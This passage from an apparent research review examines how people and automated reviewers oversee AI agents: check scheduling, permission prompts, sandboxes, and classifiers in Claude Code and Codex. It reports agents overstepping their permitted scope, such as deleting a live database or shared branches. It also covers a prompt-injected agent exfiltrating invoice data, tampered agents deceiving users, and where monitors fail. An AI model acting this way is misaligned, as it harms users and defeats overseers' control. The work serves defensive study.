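Participants compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that the exact timing of checks matters. Zhou and colleagues tested timing in computer simulations, where their schedule was slightly faster than the best random schedule. A designer who doesn't know an agent's accuracy at each step could probably get much of the benefit from a few roughly placed checks.

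### If the reviewer looks and does not see

Zhou and colleagues' formula assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result recognises it, but in five of the 40 tasks they observed, participants failed to identify an error. In three of those, participants saw that the result was unexpected but couldn't find the step that caused it, partly because they thought the agent would correct itself later.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested recognition more directly. Thirty-six people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error the automatic tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met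 all the requirements at four or five out of five.

Participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so too few checks cannot explain most of these failures. But in 23 of those cases, their only extra checks were general ones, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the bill should then be zero.

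Half the time, participants never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In the 35 cases where they did, they failed to understand it only five times. A checkpoint that shows only the current state and the question "Is this right?" leaves them to find that evidence themselves.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

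Missed errors lower the expected time in the formula because the user doesn't spend time diagnosing and repairing them. In the two-step task at 90% accuracy, with one check at the end, the expected time falls from 1.88 units to 1.32 if the user recognises a wrong result only 40% of the time, but about 12% of the finished tasks are then wrong. Comparing completion times alone would favour this careless reviewer, even though the careful one does better overall once each wrong result causes a loss equivalent to more than about 4.6 units of time.

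An intermediate check can also hide an error. Zhou and colleagues assume that once the user has approved a step, everything up to and including that step is right, so any later search for an error starts after it. If the user approved a wrong date at step 4 and notices at step 10 that the booking is odd, they will search steps 5 to 10 and miss the cause.

Vigilance may also depend on what the user has just seen. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task without errors came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, anyone who schedules checks as if users were equally attentive at each one will overestimate how many defects users catch after a run of successes.

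### Counting harm as well as time

Zhou and colleagues count only time, and they acknowledge that an agent's mistake can do far more harm than the delay from redoing a step. Redoing the work can't recall an email sent to the wrong person or restore a permanently deleted file.

The two-step example shows how easily this can change the best schedule. Suppose step 1 prepares a price quotation and step 2 emails it to a customer. At 90% accuracy per step, checking only at the end saves 0.79 units compared with checking after each step. But an average of 0.11 wrong quotations per task go out, because nobody checks step 1 before the email is sent. Checking step 1 first is therefore worthwhile if avoiding a wrong quotation is worth more than 0.79 ÷ 0.11, or about seven units. If a unit is ten seconds, that is little more than a minute of the user's time.

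This calculation again assumes that the user recognises a wrong quotation, and it covers only mistakes in step 1. A check after step 2 comes too late to stop an email going to the wrong address, so the user would have to approve the address before the agent sends the email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future schedules include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

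Some participants already thought this way. They wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and were content to check a grocery order at the end. But the simulated shopping agent had the lowest accuracy per step of the three, so it often failed at a task that seemed trivial to users.

### When several agents share one person

In both models, the reviewer has one job at a time. Someone who runs five agents may find several questions waiting, and answering one delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, where agents need missing information, such as which time zone a sales report should use. An agent can ask the person, search old records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

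Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point the agent does better to interrupt the person than to search again.

An agent with other work to do can sometimes benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working while the person answers. An agent that has finished everything else has to wait for the answer. The best order for the questions therefore depends on what all the agents are doing, and the paper proves that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best. The paper's method estimates, for each pair of tasks, how much each would delay the other. In simulations, it reduced total costs by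 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

These costs include delay, searching, interruptions and the person's time, but not wrong answers, because in the model, the person always answers correctly. The cost of each answer also stays the same however many questions the person has already faced, so an agent never has a reason to hold back a question to avoid tiring the person.

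## Choosing which outputs a person should see

Even a well-timed question takes some of the reviewer's attention. Few of the 1,000 actions an agent might take in a day need a person's judgement, so designers try to show the reviewer only those few.

### Sorting actions by possible damage

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much harm they would do if wrong. Software first blocks actions that a deny rule forbids, then allows those that an allow rule covers, and sends the rest to a person.

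Whether a person should check an action depends partly on how hard the action is to undo. Suppose one action in 500 is wrong and a check finds 70% of errors. If the action deletes temporary files that take two minutes to rebuild, a check saves about 0.2 seconds on average. If it deletes a database that takes 40 hours of work to restore, a check saves more than three minutes on average, so a one-minute check is worth making only for the database.

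People may disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an LLM label 125 mostly difficult agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer marked 45 actions as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87. The gap shows how much the labels depend on tolerance for risk, but it doesn't measure how far real reviewers would differ, because no people took part.

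A rule that classifies commands by their text can also get them wrong. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which clears build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, while in another it removes the source code and its history. A rule that classes the command as harmless lets it run in both projects, and the first sign of failure is missing work. A rule that is too cautious fails more visibly, because it produces prompts that users learn to click through or turn off.

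### Confining the agent

An agent confined to a sandbox can take many actions without approval. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in the company's illustrative sample stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

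A sandbox does not protect what is inside it, so an agent that is allowed to edit a project can also ruin it without any approval prompt appearing. Wu, Chen and colleagues report that in the default Codex setup, most of the harms they tested would never reach the automated reviewer because they happen within the workspace.

A sandbox that is too tight produces frequent requests to leave it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends adjusting the boundary when too many mundane actions need review. But Wang and colleagues found that users keep widening what agents may do by clicking "always allow", and that only two of the products they studied offered any way to narrow it again. They trace a July 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work.

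### Approving a plan

Approving or rejecting a plan can save a user from making dozens of decisions about individual commands, and users evidently read plans, since they reject 39% of them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts that plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it and then either review each edit or let the automated reviewer take over.

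Approving a plan gives the agent authority over steps the plan may not mention. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan that repeated the user's phrase would not have made clear which branches to delete. When an agent follows the plan but misunderstands the user, the mistake usually shows only in the result.

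*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that precise limits can help keep coding agents within their permitted scope. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests did not say exactly which items the agent could touch. Claude Code made changes outside the permitted scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. The researchers then repeated the tasks with requests that stated which environment, owner and software they covered, and no agent proposed an action outside those limits.

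These statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users may not think to mention that a colleague's files are in the same folder. A plan is still a good place to ask, because the user is already thinking about the task.

### Writing rules in advance

Standing rules let users make a recurring decision once. Yan's August 2026 experiment, the source of the earlier figures for plainly worded prompts, compared such rules with two alternatives. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions over a simulated day, seven of them unrequested.

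One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

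| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated review first (44 people) | Standing rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules removed about 40% of the prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved with rules could easily be due to chance.

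Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the action came up. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 unrequested actions and approved 133. Only 15 unrequested actions ran because of an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, a participant was prompted to approve an action after saying, before the task, that the assistant should never take it. Participants approved 24 of these.

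Both attempts to read private information were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any necessary work. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for this category, and 23 chose "ask". But the participants could not know in advance what would happen that day, and "never" rules in the other categories blocked 11 necessary actions.

People with rules may have approved more when asked because they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also added 19 of the 35 people in this group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The rules covered broad categories, and people might find it easier to commit to a rule that allows messages to one known recipient than to a rule about all messages.

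### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can judge each action in context, which a fixed rule cannot do. Anthropic's published design for Claude Code combines such a reviewer with the other methods. Deny rules and explicit "ask" rules apply first. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review. The reviewer handles most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It ignores any allow rule known to be broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

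In that design, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate filter scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the project, such as whether the destination for code is public.

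The reviewer has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

Each review starts with a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

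When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a return to manual approval more likely means that the agent keeps running into the same limit. The user then has to judge an unusual situation after perhaps hours without following the work.

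### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic also tested the design on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the design missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

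Yang and colleagues found far higher miss rates when requests were vague. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. These results are consistent with the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, because that experiment used clearly dangerous commands. In Yang and colleagues' study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read.

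Using a stronger model did not reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software blocks an action when the model gives no answer. Stating the limits reduced all three products' miss rates on the same actions to between 8% and 26%, and they blocked only 2% or 3% of permitted actions.

Reviewers can also lack information about a command's effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. The system keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

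They tested it on 102 tasks in which a requested tool also destroyed a file and 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. In a version of Claude Code that used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, replacing the built-in review design with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

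Sending a message from the computer cannot be undone, so Caper disables the network during a trial run and reports attempted connections. A person still has to decide beforehand whether to send an email or make a payment.

Automated checks can also direct a reviewer's attention to parts of a written answer. Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *VeriLA*, trained a model on human judgements to flag faulty steps in mathematical solutions. The model was right about 88% of the time on average. For the largest of the four problem sets, however, the researchers kept only the 973 of 1,975 steps on which all three human annotators agreed. This excluded the doubtful steps, which a person would most need to see.

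### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automated reviewer in real use. It studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity the company tested.

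Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience, caution or the kind of work they were doing. The percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally harmful. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged or graded in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

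The grading may also have favoured the automated reviewer. If the grader and the reviewer both misread a vague request as permission, the reviewer allows the action and the grader does not count it as unrequested harm. The comparison is encouraging, but it cannot establish that switching modes cuts serious harm by more than half.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. An automated reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions would catch 1.78 of the two on average. If it also flags 1% of the 998 safe actions, it raises about ten false alarms. A person who receives every alert sees about 12, and 15% of them are for dangerous actions.

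The 1% is an assumption, and published rates are both lower and higher. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from its employees' ordinary work with an earlier version of the reviewer. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code blocked about 12% of permitted actions in simulated banking and messaging tasks.

| Safe actions flagged | False alarms | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
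| 0.4% (Anthropic) | 4.0 | 5.8 | 31% |
| 1% (assumed) | 10.0 | 11.8 | 15% |
| 12% (Yang and colleagues) | 119.8 | 121.5 | 1.5% |

Rarer danger makes the alerts less informative. With two dangerous actions in 10,000 and the 0.4% rate, only about 4% of alerts are real.

A count of blocked actions shows little about whether a reviewer is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block at least one action in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions.

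Even at that rate, someone who supervises ten such agents would receive about 58 alerts a day, 40 of them false. They would learn that most alerts are false, just as users learn that most permission prompts are routine. If they can also release actions that the reviewer has stopped, they may release dangerous ones by mistake. Participants in Yan's automated-review group refused only 54% of the unrequested actions passed to them, although seven of their ten prompts were for such actions. If people refused the same share of dangerous actions, the overall catch rate would fall from 89% to 48% (0.89 × 54%).

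Turan used a simulation to show how a designer could refer too many actions to a reviewer who tires. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Referring 64% of the 125 actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring all of them let 57% through. For a reviewer who could handle 50 actions before tiring, the best share to refer was 72%. These results depend on the assumed fatigue, and most of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real workplace.

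Claude Code and Codex avoid much of this burden by telling the agent about a blocked action before involving a person. After the seven refusals in OpenAI's sample, the agent found another way four times and asked the user three times. With this approach, the agent can usually respond to a false alarm by trying again, without a person having to make a decision.

### Whether a person should still approve

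The case for removing human review is strong for routine actions. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer, and frequent prompts lead people to turn protection off. By November 2026, Anthropic had made automated review the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan, with some exceptions. It still warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety".

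A person can still oversee an agent without being prompted to approve each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, which works only if they notice those signs in time.

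One objection concerns accountability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that automated monitoring should direct scarce human attention while a named person makes the final decision. But it warns that this person may see too little, arrive too late or lack the authority to stop the work. Someone who clicks through hundreds of prompts has their name on every decision but did not make most of them. An organisation could more fairly hold a person responsible for the agent's boundaries, its standing rules and a few important approvals.

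Wang and colleagues raise the harder objection that some information exists only in the user's head. Whether an agent may delete every temporary file in a folder depends on how the user works, and a more capable model cannot supply a preference nobody has stated. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since clearer limits helped where stronger models did not. The results also suggest asking the user about those limits before work begins, because a later prompt about one command may not reveal that a limit is missing.

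Two models may also make the same mistake. Two automated reviewers that each miss 11% of dangerous actions will together miss about 1.2% if their errors are independent, but still 11% if they miss the same actions. Wang and colleagues argue that having one LLM guard another is circular, because whatever misleads the agent may also mislead its guard. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and guard and missed 80% of out-of-scope actions. Codex used two different OpenAI models and missed 93%, so using different models is not enough when both lack the same facts.

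People make different kinds of mistakes from an automated reviewer, but that alone does not make them a useful backup. The paid testers caught little that the automated reviewer had missed. They saw only the text of the command, and might have caught more if the prompt had listed the files the command would delete.

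## Designing the question and the evidence shown with it

A good permission prompt shows what the action will really do, where the request came from, and evidence that is quick to check. An example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why a short description may not be enough, even for someone who reads every word.

### Rewriting a poor prompt

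A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Along the way, the agent reads a note from a vendor that contains malicious instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission:

> Send `report.csv` to the external auditor?
>
> **Allow** · **Deny**

The user wants the auditor to receive an email, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the file contains the data the user wanted to hold back, so the prompt gives the user no reason to open the file or trace the agent's earlier steps, which are the only ways to find out.

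A better prompt for the same action might look like this, with an invented number of rows:

> **Your instruction:** "Send the external auditor summary totals only."
>
> **What will happen:** The agent will email `report.csv` to the auditor. Besides the totals, the file contains 412 rows copied from supplier invoices. You cannot recall the email.
>
> **Where this came from:** You asked for the email. The agent added the invoice rows after reading a vendor's note.
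>
> **Check:** Open the file at the first copied row · Open the vendor's note
>
> **Send totals only** · **Send nothing** · **Send the file as it is**

The prompt repeats the user's instruction word for word because the user may have given it an hour earlier. It shows the instruction next to the effect, so the user can see the conflict without reconstructing the agent's work. The links open the rows and the note directly, so checking takes seconds. The three buttons let the user object to the invoice rows without cancelling the email.

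The description has to come from a reliable record, because if the agent writes it, whatever misled the agent may also mislead the user. Hossain and colleagues therefore use separate software that records what the agent reads, writes and sends. When the agent creates a file, the software links it to every source that went into it, so it can trace the file back to the invoices before the agent sends it. If any details of the action change after the user approves it, the software checks the action again.

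Such a record can still be ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues' own interface describes the attachment as "built from raw invoice rows". That would also be true of a harmless file of totals, since the agent has to calculate totals from the rows. The rewritten prompt avoids this by describing what the file contains, but software would have to inspect the file to produce that description.

### How people answered four versions

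Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The last contained the same facts as the third, but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

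| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instruction and combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

People refused more legitimate requests as the prompts became fuller, so greater suspicion may explain part of the improvement, but it would not explain all of it. Under the signal detection assumptions from the first section, people shown the short description would have caught about 57% of unsafe requests if they had been suspicious enough to refuse 14.2% of legitimate ones. People shown the combined effect caught 75.8%, which suggests that they were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

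Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, people who saw the combined effect approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster, but they still had to read the facts, and their workload was similar. It was 43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 44 for the log and 27 for the short description.

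Stating the combined effect did not help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead. Nobody has tested either format on reviewers.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, the recording software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. It raised false alerts on five of 120 legitimate actions. A reassuring summary of a missed violation could make a reviewer less likely to look further. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this effect in an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. They also propose sending uncertain cases to a person, with a clear statement of what evidence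 is missing.

There is even less evidence about how other proposals would work with people. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) build the approval prompt from the action the browser is about to take and show whether its details came from the user or from a web page, but they tested this with a simulated approver. Caper, described in the previous section, tries out a command and reports what changed, which improved the decisions of automated reviewers. People might find the same report just as useful, or they might learn to click past it.

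### Warnings and the work they leave

A simpler approach is to leave the output as it is and add a warning. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three warnings in a study of 303 people. Participants used agents for everyday and professional tasks such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the agent's information, memory or tools so that it would deceive the user.

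One group saw a single notice at the start. Another saw a small reminder beside every response. The third saw an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a risk. That rate was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The rate of correctly describing the problem was lower, rising from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

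Even the best of these results is poor, since people who saw an alert about suspicious output still reported nothing unusual three-quarters of the time. The alert may have raised the noticing rate merely by telling people that something was wrong, so the rise in correct descriptions is better evidence that it helped. Every task contained a deception, so the study cannot show how often the warnings would make people distrust sound work. It also measured what people reported, not whether they prevented the harm.

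The group sizes are unclear too. The paper's description of the method gives about 100 people per group, while its results give 183 for the notice and 60 for each of the others. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% matches the group sizes in the results. If those are right, the groups were less balanced than described, and only about 20 people tried each task with the alert.

The alert made much more difference in some tasks than in others:

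| Task | Noticed a risk with the notice | Noticed a risk with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question by web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Replying to email | 9.3% | 15% |

Hidden text had made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in the cover letter, which anyone could see by rereading it. The web search agent had invented its citations, which a user could discover by trying to open one. The transport agent had added $10 to a competitor's fare. This would not look wrong on the screen, so the user would have to look up the real fare elsewhere. The email agent had sent private information to an attacker and deleted the messages, so there was little left to check.

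Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption works when the check that follows is easy. They did not measure how hard each check was, and the tasks differed in other ways. But their explanation fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a highlighted path reduced over-reliance only when it saved people a lot of work.

A warning can also reassure people. Many participants who saw the reminder or alert but missed the problem said they trusted agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the problem also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it did (4.59 versus 3.96 out of five). So a designer who chose warnings by user satisfaction might keep one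 that didn't help people notice problems.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. Doctors and pilots used similar methods long before LLMs, such as working through a checklist or ruling out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent.

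They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. One group worked alone. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. The other groups met one of three forcing designs:

- **Answer first.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
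- **Wait.** Participants saw a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **Ask for it.** The suggestion stayed hidden until participants clicked a button.

As a group, the forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two designs that showed explanations immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, who may have needed the help least.

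These drawbacks would matter more at work than in a single experiment. A 30-second wait before each of 200 outputs adds 100 minutes to a reviewer's day. If the reviewer can turn the wait off or answer email during it, the benefit may disappear. Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes effort, and it didn't fully protect the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study from the AI's errors. They gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them with a wrong one.

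More specific questions may achieve more with less effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan with 214 people doing writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions. A plan for summarising product reviews might assume that all reviewers used the same version of the product. Another group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none.

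The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental load. Asking both sets gave no additional benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. As with Buçinca and colleagues' designs, users' opinions did not match what worked, but here the better design was not more tiring. People can often check an assumption against what they already know, while to work out the result of a changed step they have to imagine a whole new draft.

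Designers can also show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for food scientists. An LLM answers questions using a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, and the scientist can inspect the retrieved facts before seeing the answer. In an example from an earlier version, someone asks why spinach is good for gout. The list of recognised terms includes gout but not spinach, so the system never looked up spinach. A reader who sees the list first is more likely to notice this than one who has already read a fluent answer.

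Six researchers with food science experience tried the finished system, and some traced problems back to the evidence. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors. It also showed that, however evidence is displayed, users have no way to notice a missing fact if it is in neither the retrieved material nor their own knowledge.

### A second opinion in colour

A system can also flag the answers that reviewers should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after their earlier trial had shown how much planted errors lowered physicians' scores. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

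The trial's treatment group saw two cues that other participants did not. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the colour. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant one above that but below 100%, and green meant 100%.

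Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85% and produce a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 95% average just over 98% but produce only an orange light.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, as marked by blinded reviewers, than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show how much the cues helped with the three flawed recommendations or whether they hurt with the three sound ones. The gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points if the cues had no effect on the sound ones, and about 19 if they lowered scores there by four points by making physicians distrust good advice. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across colours, which would help to tell these possibilities apart.

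The trial also tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light probably helped more than a general reminder could, because it gave physicians new information about each case. It made checking less work by showing them where to focus.

That benefit depends on the three LLMs recognising the errors. The researchers inserted these errors deliberately, which may have made them easier for other models to spot than ChatGPT's own mistakes. One of the three raters was the same model that supplied the recommendations, and it might give a high rating to an error it would make itself. A wrong recommendation with a green light would be especially dangerous, since the physician would take the colour as a reason to be less careful. The registered design keeps a standard safety warning on the screen with every green light, but physicians can easily ignore a warning they see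 each time.

### Help from the AI under review

Reviewers can also question the AI or use it to guide their research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested both approaches in two experiments on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants in both experiments knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

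The first experiment involved 192 people and questions that are hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, talked to the model as they wished and then estimated again. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers.

Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A balanced pair of arguments can give someone a reason to doubt the model's answer whether it is right or wrong. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a three-point loss on the right answers would cancel a nine-point gain on the wrong ones.

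In the second experiment, participants checked long answers from the same model by searching online. One group also received a structured guide, written by the model, for evaluating its claims. The guide gave no overall advantage. After searching, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. People may have searched for support and found it, since a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. In an activity log, their searching would look like careful review.

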